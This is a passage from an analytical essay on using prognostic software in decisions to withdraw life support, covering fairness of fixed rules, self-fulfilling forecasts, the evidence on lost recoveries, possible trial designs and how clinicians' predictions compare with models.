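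The first half of the dilemma seems too strong. Advice that people are free to reject can still make them reconsider, which is why doctors ask for second opinions. Byrnes and Robinson reply that a human ethicist gives reasons that a doctor has to answer, and can learn facts in conversation that aren't recorded on a form. That is an advantage for a hospital that has an ethicist, but a rural hospital may be choosing between a program and nobody. It could also consult an ethicist elsewhere by video call, which would keep the conversation and cost less than a permanent post. For decisions as rare and serious as ending life support, a video call seems a better way to save money than a program.

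### Rules written in advance

A hospital or health service could instead decide by fixed rule. It might stop life support for every patient whose forecast is below 1%, or rank patients by a formula, as American hospitals do for liver transplants. Like a published threshold in software, such a rule is the same for everyone and open to criticism. People also write it before they know whose life it will affect, and no relative or doctor has to feel that they personally chose a death. These advantages matter most when patients compete for the same treatment, because then someone will go without it whatever the doctors do.

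Small choices in a formula can have strange results. Prince and colleagues suggest that one way to ration treatment would be to rank patients by cost and by chance of success, then multiply the two ranks, with the lowest score coming first. Suppose three patients need the same bed. Treating Ann would cost £100,000 with a 10% chance of success, treating Bill £101,000 with a 90% chance, and treating Carol £102,000 with an 89% chance. Ann ranks first on cost and third on success, so she scores 1 × 3 = 3. Bill scores 2 × 1 = 2, and Carol scores 3 × 2 = 6. Carol comes behind Ann, although her treatment costs only £2,000 more and is almost nine times as likely to succeed, because ranking ignores the size of the differences.

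Prince and colleagues also mention a metric that avoids this by comparing the cost of treatment with the quality-adjusted life years it would bring. A year in full health counts as one, and a year in poor health counts as less. But if the same £60,000 operation would give a 40-year-old 30 such years and a 70-year-old ten, it costs £2,000 a year for the younger patient and £6,000 for the older. A disabled patient's years may count for less from the start. Critics call such rules ageist and ableist, and a defender has to argue that these differences are fair. Using the formula means making the same sort of judgement about quality of life that Texas forbids its committees to make.

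Even a rule that ignores cost, age and disability can treat groups unequally. In an invented example, a forecast gives every patient either a 5% or a 50% chance of recovery and is exactly right on average for both groups below. The hospital stops treatment for every patient given a 5% chance.

| | Sicker group | Healthier group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% | 80 | 20 |
| Patients at 50% | 20 | 80 |
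| Would recover if treated | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| Would recover, but the rule stops treatment | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 41 (2%) |

A patient who would have recovered is about twelve times as likely to lose that chance if she belongs to the sicker group. The forecast isn't biased in the usual sense, since 5% means 5% in both groups. Prince and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and others that a score generally can't be accurate in this way for each group and also have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose which kind of fairness to give up. Removing race or sex from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, partly because other facts, such as a particular illness, can stand in for them.

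Prince and colleagues suggest that software could show how a patient would fare under several standards of fairness, and that people with the proper authority could then choose between the standards. This is more transparent than a single score, but it loses much of the appeal of a fixed rule, because somebody again has to decide about a patient whose name they know.

Fixed rules seem easiest to defend when treatment is scarce, because the alternative is to let doctors bargain for their own patients. They are harder to defend for the woman on day 4 if nobody else needs her ventilator, since a rule would then override her values without helping anyone. A strict cut-off would also be hard to correct, because once doctors treat no one below it, they can't learn whether any of those patients would have recovered with treatment.

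## When acting on a forecast makes it come true

A hospital can lose the chance to correct its forecasts even without a strict cut-off. Suppose the team stops the woman's ventilator on day 4 because the software gave her an 8% chance of living independently. After she dies, her record shows a pessimistic forecast followed by a death, whether or not she would have woken up if treatment had continued.

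A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts because people act on it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar patient, Hans, who is also 62. His tests after a cardiac arrest suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to stop treatment. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but they worry that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

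Deaths like this make up much of the record that doctors and software learn from. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* found that 71% of the in-hospital deaths at two Dutch trauma centres followed withdrawal of treatment. A pessimistic forecast can also reduce a patient's chances before anyone suggests stopping treatment, because doctors may not offer her the surgery or brain-pressure monitoring they would offer someone with better prospects.

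### How a flag can look 96% right

In an invented example, software flags 100 patients as hopeless. If doctors kept treating all of them, 20 would recover, so the flag is right for 80 of them. The doctors stop treatment for 80 of the 100, without regard to who would recover. On average, 16 of the 20 people who could have recovered are in that group, and they die. Only four patients recover, so the hospital concludes from its audit that the flag was right 96% of the time.

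The general relationship is

observed recovery share = true recovery share × (1 − withdrawal rate)

which here gives 0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.04. If the doctors had stopped treatment for all 100 patients, the observed share would have been zero whatever the true share was, and the flag would have looked perfect.

This affects the action threshold as well as the audit. The p in the threshold formula is the probability of recovery if treatment continues, but software trained on ordinary hospital records estimates the probability of recovery where doctors often stop treatment. Suppose doctors had withdrawn life support from half of the earlier patients like the woman on day 4, again without regard to who would recover. An observed recovery rate of 8% would then mean that 16% would have recovered if treatment had continued for all of them.

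The formula assumes independence, meaning that doctors are as likely to stop treating a patient who would recover as one who wouldn't. Most doctors presumably do better, since they examine their patients and keep treating those who show signs of waking. The formula should then use the withdrawal rate among patients who would have recovered, which nobody can measure directly. The table below keeps the same 100 patients and 80 withdrawals, and changes only how well the doctors choose which patients to stop treating.

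| How doctors choose the 80 | Recoveries lost | Recoveries seen | Flag looks right | Recovery among the 20 still treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to who would recover | 16 | 4 | 96% | 20% |
| With some skill | 8 | 12 | 88% | 60% |
| Perfectly | 0 | 20 | 80% | 100% |

The true recovery share is 20% in every row. An audit that counts each withdrawal as a correct forecast finds this share only if doctors never stop treating someone who would recover, while leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn works only if doctors' choices are unrelated to who would recover. Doctors could also be more likely to stop treating patients who would recover than those who wouldn't, for example by stopping soonest for patients who look worst because they are still heavily sedated. More recoveries would then disappear than the formula predicts.

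Prince and colleagues warn that AI could make the problem worse by using predicted outcomes as data. Suppose again that 20% of some group would recover with treatment, and that doctors stop treatment for half of them at random. Software trained on the results predicts a 10% chance of recovery. Doctors who see that forecast withdraw treatment from 80% of these patients, so only 4% recover the next year. The developers conclude that their forecast was too hopeful and lower it to 4%. Doctors then withdraw treatment from 95% of the patients, and the next version predicts 1%, although the injuries are no worse than before.

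A forecast can make itself come true only if it changes what people do. In Kusterbeck's *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (2025), May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, doubts that forecasts change much. She says intensive care scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90%, but this doesn't really affect whether a family wants to withdraw treatment. Nina Massad, a neurologist at the University of Miami, is more worried about the ICH score, which grades the severity of bleeding in the brain. Its creators discouraged doctors from using it for prognosis at the bedside, but Massad says doctors do so anyway. She and her colleagues found that, among 12,426 stroke patients, those with higher scores were more likely to have treatment withdrawn.

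Massad's association isn't proof, since patients with higher scores are also sicker. But Hua's point is weaker than it looks, because a family can act on a score without seeing it if the score has influenced the odds the team gives them.

### Better accuracy, worse outcomes

Researchers usually judge a forecast by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination, measured by the AUROC, is how well the model ranks patients. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 8% of the patients to whom it gives an 8% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proved that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after doctors start using it.

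Their proof assumes a deliberately simple world with one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before doctors have the model, they treat everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only the patients whose forecast is above a threshold. The model is "harmful" if some group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one. It is "self-fulfilling", in a narrower sense than the everyday one, if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it.

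Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised hospitals to use it less. One hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds the treatment from patients who would have benefited from it.

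Some invented figures show what happens to the AUROC:

| | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours have it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The AUROC is calculated by pairing every survivor with every patient who died. It is the share of pairs in which the survivor had the better forecast, with ties counted as half. Before the change, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, and another 4,800 are ties, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60. After the change, 20 more patients have died, so there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 4,800 of them, and 4,000 are ties. The model now looks better, with an AUROC of (4,800 + 2,000)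 / 9,600, or about 0.71.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If treatment never reduces any group's chance of a good outcome, and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the model is always self-fulfilling in this sense. If doctors previously treated everyone, using the model also harms any group that loses a helpful treatment. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the old records, so a good score in earlier tests doesn't rule out either one.

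This closely resembles intensive care, where ventilators keep patients alive and doctors withdraw them from those with the worst forecasts. A rise in the AUROC would be a sign of harm if the unit used to treat everybody, but a sign of benefit if it used to treat nobody. A hospital might also make the opposite error and scrap a model that was saving lives. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks don't happen and the AUROC falls.

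A calibration check would have caught the problem in the invented figures, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But many experts recommend updating a model when its accuracy drifts. If the developers changed the 40% to 20%, the model would be calibrated again and would still recommend withholding radiotherapy from the same patients.

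Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors adopt it only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment didn't change or it made no difference to the outcome. A model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it may therefore have had no effect on patients' outcomes.

Real intensive care units have never treated everyone or no one, and real forecasts use far more than one fact, so the theorems don't show that any particular model is harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these more realistic cases to later work. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, they did find harmful self-fulfilling models, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1. That is enough to undermine hospitals' common practice of adopting models on the strength of accuracy studies. The American and European regulators' guidance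 that van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed also concentrates on monitoring predictive performance after release.

### Estimating the lost recoveries

Once a team switches off a patient's ventilator, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed on. Researchers can instead look for similar patients whose treatment continued, or ask experts to judge each case.

Researchers applied the first method to a 2007–2009 North American trial of resuscitation methods for cardiac arrest. Of 4,265 patients who lived for at least an hour after reaching hospital, 919 died after doctors withdrew life support within about 72 hours because they expected the brain to recover poorly. The researchers calculated each patient's probability of early withdrawal from facts such as age, heart rhythm, other illnesses and hospital. They matched nearly all of the 919 with patients who had a similar probability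 but whose treatment had not stopped so early. Of these matched patients, 25% survived and 16% left hospital with no more than moderate disability. If the same held across the United States, early withdrawal would account for about 2,300 deaths a year, including those of nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered reasonably well.

These figures could easily be too high, because the researchers had no detailed data on the patients' neurological condition. A doctor who finds no pupil reflexes has good reason to expect a poor outcome, and the patient's match may have had normal reflexes. Some of the matches also died after doctors later withdrew their treatment, which biases the figures downward. The 16% is best read as a sign that the true figure is probably well above zero, not as the chance that a particular patient lost.

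Researchers have done similar work on severe head injuries with data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study. According to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024), the data covered 1,392 patients in intensive care at 18 trauma centres over seven and a half years. Ninety of the patients in the analysis died after life support was withdrawn, typically about five days after the injury, and the researchers matched 80 of them with similar patients whose treatment continued. They could follow 56 of the patients whose treatment continued to six months, by which time 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors recovered at least partial independence.

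Thirty per cent of survivors is perhaps one in seven of all the patients followed. The matched comparison also provides little evidence about the most important cases, patients for whom almost any doctor would have stopped treatment. Even in the group with the highest estimated probability of withdrawal, that probability ranged from 27% to 70%. Death and severe disability were common in that group, and recovery to partial independence appeared only at twelve months.

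Later follow-up seems to matter a great deal after head injuries. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), the Pittsburgh hospital's account of its own research, reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent by two years. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, says patients who recover well often don't start to follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury. The one-third figure applies only to people who survived the first three months, so a doctor can't quote it to a family in the first week. But the figure suggests that a model trained on outcomes at three or six months would count some later recoveries as failures.

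Some of the variation in withdrawal of life support has little to do with the patients. Ayham Alkhachroum of the University of Miami and his colleagues, whose work Kusterbeck reports, trained machine-learning models on the records of 155,639 trauma patients to predict who would have life support withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came within about 46 hours. The three most important factors were the patient's age, the level of consciousness in the emergency department, and how often that hospital withdrew life support. Software trained to forecast death from such records would partly be forecasting each hospital's habits. Alkhachroum thinks models that predict withdrawal are useful for auditing those habits, but he thinks nobody should use them to decide about a patient.

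### What the experts thought

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) tried the other method. It covered 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest at a single Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their potential for recovery uncertain. In 867 cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study counted them as uncertain because pessimism might have led doctors to hold back treatments such as dialysis.

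Thirty-eight international experts, usually three or four at a time, then reviewed every uncertain case by video. They saw the original brain scans and EEGs and could ask for more information. Each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates.

| Chance of waking and leaving hospital | At least one expert put it this high | All the experts did |
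|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 of 1,431 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise the 64% in their conclusions, but requiring only one expert out of three or four to give a patient a 1% chance is a low standard. The median estimate was below 1%, so these specialists mostly agreed with the bedside doctors. The other rows are more useful for a decision. For a patient with a threshold of 5%, at least one expert's estimate would have favoured continuing in almost a third of cases, but all the experts' estimates would have done so in only one in twenty. Elmer and colleagues' definition of a good outcome also included people who were conscious but depended on others, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the woman's 8% chance of independent life.

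It is hard to know how far to trust the experts. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less. This shows that the experts recognised obvious recoveries, but not whether they were right about the patients who died, because there was no outcome to compare those estimates with. The experts also knew how those patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal was common. Those who worked at the Pittsburgh hospital gave slightly lower estimates than the others.

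The timing is worrying however one interprets the percentages. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis at Pittsburgh came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. Yet a quarter of the patients who woke and left hospital took more than 91 hours to wake. Day 4, when the software printed its 8%, falls between 72 and 96 hours.

None of these studies shows that the withdrawals were wrong. Elmer and colleagues point out that relatives can properly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life. The harm is greatest for patients who would have wanted to continue treatment, and whose families agreed to stop because someone told them there was no realistic chance of recovery.

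### Places where treatment continues

The cleanest evidence should come from hospitals that rarely withdraw life support, because there a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Elmer and colleagues cite research from places where the law prohibits withdrawal or custom discourages it, including work by the ProNeCA group in Italy and the Korean Hypothermia Network. The Italian group concluded that brain scans and tests of the brain's electrical activity accurately predicted a poor outcome within 24 hours. This finding is a counterweight to the matching studies because it suggests that some forecasts of a poor outcome prove accurate even when doctors don't withdraw treatment.

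Brain death is another partial check, since doctors diagnose it by testing the brain rather than predicting its future. *Glasgow coma scale-pupils at 24-hours as a reliable marker* followed 36 patients with head injuries who still had the lowest possible score for consciousness and pupil reactions a day after admission. All 36 died, and 27 met the criteria for brain death. For those 27, switching off the ventilator can't explain why the forecast came true, although withholding treatment earlier might have contributed.

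The forecast was right for all 36 patients, but the study's 95% confidence interval for survival still runs from zero to 9.7%. The result is therefore compatible with the 8% that the software gave the woman on day 4. To lower the upper limit to 1%, researchers would need to see no survivors among about 370 such patients, all given full treatment.

For patients with less severe scores, waiting sometimes changes the forecast. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, 12.9% of cardiac arrest patients woke late, and in the first 48 hours they looked clinically the same as patients who never woke. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* found that 74.3% of those who woke after 72 hours had good neurological function at six months. That figure excludes patients who never woke, so the prospects were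 worse for the whole group still in a coma at 72 hours.

Researchers can't assume that doctors in a given country never withdraw treatment. In *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy*, Naito, Sakuraya and colleagues (2023) found decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment for about three in ten patients in a Japanese registry of people who received an artificial heart-lung circuit during resuscitation. Even where doctors keep the ventilator running, they may give less intensive care to someone they expect to die, which can also make the forecast come true.

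The same doubt applies to impressive accuracy figures. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which any two tests pointing to a poor outcome had a false-positive rate of 0%, meaning that no patient who recovered had two such results. Accurate tests would produce that rate, but so would inaccurate ones if doctors always withdrew treatment when both were positive. A hospital that relies on the figure should find out how many patients with two positive tests continued to receive treatment.

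### Correcting the data

Developers can try to remove the effect of past withdrawals when they build a model. The easiest way is to leave out every patient whose treatment doctors withdrew, but the remaining patients aren't representative, because doctors had a reason to keep treating them. In the middle row of the table of 100 flagged patients, this would give a recovery rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%. It also doesn't match how doctors would use the model, because on day 4 nobody knows whether the woman's treatment will continue. At the opposite extreme, developers can assume that every patient whose chance of recovery was uncertain when they died would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues calculated that this would raise the rate of good outcomes in their patients from 26% to 86%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

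Prince and colleagues discuss giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions shaped. This works if the weight is right. In the same middle row, counting each patient whose treatment stopped as half a patient gives 12 recoveries out of 20 + 40 = 60, which is the correct 20%. But the correct weight is zero in the top row and one in the bottom row. To choose the weight, developers would have to know how well doctors identify the patients who would recover, and the data don't show this.

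Training a model only on hospitals where treatment usually continues avoids much of this guesswork, but patients, intensive care and rehabilitation in Italy or South Korea may differ from those in Pittsburgh. Testing an existing model in those hospitals may be more useful than building a new one. If patients given an 8% chance of recovery recovered 15% of the time in a hospital that kept treating them, the developers would have strong grounds to suspect that treatment withdrawal in the training data had made the forecast too low, though they would still need to rule out differences between the patients.

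Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. For the woman on day 4, such a model would estimate her chance of recovery if the team continued life support for, say, another three weeks, and separately her chance if it stopped, which would be close to zero. The first estimate is the p in the threshold formula, so it is the right quantity to aim for.

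Developers who aim for it still lack the missing information. They would need data on everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the patient's chances, including things a doctor noticed but never wrote down. They would also need some patients of each kind whose treatment continued. If every hospital stops treatment for patients with a certain EEG pattern, no statistical method can reveal how many would have recovered.

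Expert estimates could fill some of those gaps, and Elmer and colleagues hope that developers will eventually build them into prognostic models. They suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts' estimates might set the limits of a credible range. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single percentage. But the process is expensive, and a model that learned from experts would reproduce any pessimism they had acquired from watching patients die after withdrawal.

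### Trials that hospitals could run

Researchers can't ethically randomise which patients are taken off ventilators, but they can randomise which clinicians see the forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial that shows the model's output to some clinicians and not others, and compares their patients' outcomes. If patients do worse when doctors see the forecast, the model is harmful, however accurate it looks.

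Such a trial is practical. Scales, Golan and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest*, ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of patients or hospitals switch to a new way of working at different, randomly chosen times. They aimed to reduce premature decisions based on unreliable early signs. Since every participating hospital eventually gets the change, this design may be easier to accept than one that leaves half of them without it.

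But the trial would have to be very large. Suppose a model lowered the rate of good recovery from 26% to 24%. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 7,500 patients in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because patients in the same hospital tend to resemble each other. The Pittsburgh centre took over twelve years to collect 2,391 patients. Only a large network of hospitals could detect harm of that size, even though it would mean two fewer good recoveries for every 100 patients.

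Researchers would also have to decide what counts as doing better. If they counted only survival, any software that discouraged withdrawal would probably score better, even if it kept people alive in conditions they would have refused. A trial would also compare the software with current practice, in which doctors already withdraw treatment on uncertain grounds, so it could show that the model does no additional harm without showing that 8% is the right number.

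A hospital could test forecasting software without randomising anyone by storing its forecasts where the treating team can't see them. The software then couldn't influence the team's decisions, although the doctors' own pessimism still would. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, takes a similar approach. An outside doctor assesses each unconscious patient's prognosis after 72 hours and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Presumed poor recovery isn't an acceptable reason to withdraw it before then. But a protocol isn't enough by itself. Elmer and colleagues report that early withdrawal against recommendations has been common even in research that tried to prevent it.

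Families who choose to continue treatment despite a poor forecast provide another source of evidence. If a family continues for religious reasons, its decision may have little to do with the patient's medical chances, so it comes close to the independence that the simple formula assumes. A register of these patients, recording the original forecast and the outcome a year later, would give a fairer test than a sample that doctors had selected for signs of improvement. It would require only the use of patients' data. The sample would be small, and these patients might differ from others in other ways, but it would include outcomes that hospitals otherwise rarely see.

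In the meantime, a doctor who reads 8% on a screen should ask how many of the earlier patients behind that figure died after treatment was withdrawn. If half did, the woman's chance of recovery with continued treatment could still be 8%, provided their doctors never stopped treating someone who would have recovered. If those doctors chose blindly, it could be 16%. If her threshold was 10%, the decision depends on how well they judged their patients, and her family can't learn that from the software.

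## Whether clinicians' overrides improve on the forecast

A forecast distorted by past withdrawals may still be more accurate than the judgement that replaces it. Before encouraging doctors to override the 8% forecast, a hospital would want to know how often their overrides are right, and how often they would need to be right to justify encouraging them.

### How often an override has to be right

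In an invented example, software chooses between two options in 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. Clinicians then override it in 100 cases chosen at random. They correct about 15 errors and replace about 85 right answers with wrong ones, so the number of right answers falls from 850 to about 780.

If q is the share of overrides that are right, the general relationship is

change in right answers = number of overrides × (2q − 1)

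Overrides break even when q is one half, meaning that the software is wrong in half the cases clinicians override. That is hard to achieve because the software is wrong in only 15% of all cases. Whatever prompts clinicians to override must be at least 85/15, or about 5.7, times as common when the software is wrong as when it is right. Meehl's broken leg easily meets that standard, but a doctor's feeling that a patient looks better than forecast probably doesn't.

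These calculations treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If withdrawing life support from someone who would have recovered is instead nine times as bad as continuing it for someone who wouldn't, overriding recommendations to withdraw reduces expected harm when more than one in ten of those overrides is right (9q > 1 − q).

If only one override in ten has to be right for overriding to do more good than harm, even random overrides can help. Suppose 15% of the software's recommendations to withdraw were wrong. A doctor who overrode 100 of them at random would, on average, prevent 15 harms worth nine units each and cause 85 harms worth one unit each, for a net gain of 50 units. That gain would come from a badly set threshold in the software rather than from the doctor's judgment. On these values, the software should recommend withdrawal only for patients whose chance of recovery is below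 10%, but the patients it selected have an average chance of 15%. The hospital should correct the threshold rather than rely on doctors to override it.

If the hospital uses a 10% chance of recovery as its threshold, the strength of evidence a doctor needs to override the forecast depends on how close the forecast is to 10%. By Bayes' rule, the updated odds of recovery are the forecast odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the sign the doctor has noticed. This ratio is how many times as common the sign is in patients who recover as in patients who don't.

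| Forecast chance of recovery | Likelihood ratio needed to bring it to 10% |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3 |
| 4% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 11 |

If a patient's forecast chance of recovery is 8%, a nurse's impression that the patient turned towards her daughter's voice could justify more time on the ventilator, provided the forecast doesn't already include it. At 1%, it almost certainly wouldn't. If the screen shows only "withdraw", the doctor can't tell which forecast the patient has, and she will probably override too rarely at 8% and too often at 1%.

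### How well intensive care staff forecast

*Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (Boeck, Pargger and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts by staff and by models for the same patients. The researchers recruited 961 adults who had recently gone on a ventilator in five European intensive care units. A nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor each rated the patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also collected 62 objective markers, such as age, kidney function and level of consciousness. They built models from the first half of the patients and tested them on the second half.

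The staff ranked patients at least as well as the models did. Junior doctors had an AUROC of 0.78, senior doctors 0.75 and nurses 0.74, while models that used all the markers scored between 0.67 and 0.72. All the models did considerably worse on the new patients than on those they were trained on.

This result is tentative evidence against Meehl's side. The models were trained on data from only 480 patients. The staff, unlike the models, could also influence the outcome, so self-fulfilling forecasts may explain part of the staff's advantage.

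The staff's predictions were poorly calibrated. When they put a patient's chance of survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher, so about half of the patients given a 30% chance lived. Doctors and nurses were equally pessimistic, and the pattern held across centres, age groups, and medical and surgical patients. If treatment decisions based on pessimistic predictions contributed to some of the deaths, the staff were even more pessimistic than these figures suggest.

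Surgeons show a similar pattern. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of 34 studies covering 33,657 patients, found that surgeons ranked patients well by risk of death but consistently overestimated that risk. One explanation it offers is that surgeons remember patients who died more readily than those who went home without trouble. In *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, surgeons and anaesthetists made 919 predictions about 482 patients undergoing this irreversible operation. They also overestimated the risk of death within a year, and the higher the risk they predicted, the more they overestimated it.

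After cardiac arrest, however, staff have erred in the opposite direction, by being too hopeful. In *Are providers overconfident in predicting outcome after cardiac arrest?* (2020), 65 critical care and neurology clinicians made 470 assessments from case descriptions based on 62 real patients. They were right about survival 66% of the time and about functional recovery 74% of the time, and at least nine in ten of their errors were too hopeful. Because 49 of the 62 patients died and only nine recovered good function, always predicting death would have been right about 79% of the time, and always predicting poor function about 85%.

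That comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians because some of these patients probably died after a team withdrew life support. Hospitals should check how the patients died before using such results to teach doctors to be more pessimistic.

The clinicians' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They typically rated their confidence at 80 out of 100, but it explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy about survival and 18% about function. Clinicians also differed widely in accuracy. If two were picked at random, the better one's odds of correctly predicting the same patient's function would typically be more than five times the other's. Even the experts who reviewed the Pittsburgh deaths for Elmer and colleagues often disagreed.

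Doctors can also be too hopeful about patients who are certainly dying. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they foresaw only 37% of the deaths that came that soon. Doctors are therefore too pessimistic about some groups of patients and too optimistic about others. Staff overestimated deaths among the ventilated patients, about a quarter of whom died within 28 days, while clinicians underestimated deaths among the cardiac arrest patients, nearly four-fifths of whom died. Doctors may adjust too little for how common death is among the patients they are treating. If so, telling them the usual survival rate for similar patients might correct much of the error.

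A small study of severe stroke shows why a prediction that is usually right may still not be good enough. In *Predictive accuracy of physicians' estimates of outcome after severe stroke*, doctors predicted a poor functional outcome for 45 patients and were right about 42 of them (93%). The other three were among only ten patients in the study who had a good outcome. The doctors were therefore wrong about 30% of the patients who did well, although with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 65%. Three in 45 is about a 7% chance of a good outcome, which is enough to justify continuing treatment for a patient who would want it for a 5% chance, but not for one who would want at least 10%. The doctors were less reliable about quality of life. Three of the eight patients they expected to have an unsatisfactory quality of life found it satisfactory.

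It is unclear how much weight a hospital should give nurses' forecasts. *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience* (Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues, 2022) found no statistically significant difference between nurses (AUROC 0.85) and physicians (0.90) in predicting death in intensive care among 162 surgical patients in Ghent. But in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), physicians at one Shanghai unit were right 90% of the time and nurses 64%. Only 15 nurses took part, so the gap may reflect that unit more than nursing in general.

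How clinicians compare with other models depends heavily on the model and on what it has to predict. In *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*, emergency department doctors and nurses predicted critical illness within three days far better (0.83 and 0.84) than an early-warning score did (0.64). Machine learning seems strongest when the event is close and monitoring data are plentiful. In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues report early results in which their models predicted imminent circulatory or lung failure better than intensive care clinicians did. HealthExec's *Algorithm guides care of ICU patients at risk of acute kidney injury* reports that a model only equalled physicians at predicting kidney injury, though it could curb their tendency to overestimate the risk.

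Forecasts of survival are less impressive. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* pooled 46 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.82, measured on the data used to build the models, which tends to inflate the result. Logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, averaged 0.84. A language model can now do about as well without special training for the task. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a Swiss study in which ChatGPT-4 scored 0.85 on cardiac arrest patients, compared with 0.83 for established clinical scores.

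The woman's family could not learn from any of these figures whether the predicted outcome occurs in about 8% of patients given a forecast of 8%. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* points out that this match between forecast and outcome, called calibration, is what matters when a doctor discusses a predicted risk of death with a family, and that most published tests of intensive care scores report only how well the scores rank patients.

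Better evidence about human forecasts may be on the way. Find Trial's *ICU clinicians' early judgment of six-month recovery after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a planned study sponsored by Ghent's university hospital. Within 24 hours of each patient's admission, staff at nine sites are to predict brain recovery and quality of life for some 1,000 patients in all.

### Using both forecasts

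Boeck and colleagues also tested whether a severity score could add to the staff's estimates. They sorted patients into three groups by the staff's estimate, then divided each group into three by SAPS II, a standard severity score. In every group, patients with a good score survived significantly more often than patients with a bad one. The score therefore contained information that the staff had missed or underweighted, even though the staff ranked patients slightly better than the score did overall. Combining the two improved the ranking and reduced the overestimation of death.

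This suggests that the doctor's estimate could be combined with the forecast instead of replacing it, as an override does. A formula would include her estimate as one more input, with a weight based on her colleagues' past record. Meehl's argument allows for this, but the formula would still need testing on new patients, and a decisive fact that it omits, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, would still justify an override.

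Where staff and score disagree, Boeck and colleagues recommend treating the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, much as Pozzi and colleagues do.

### When clinicians can see the software's answer

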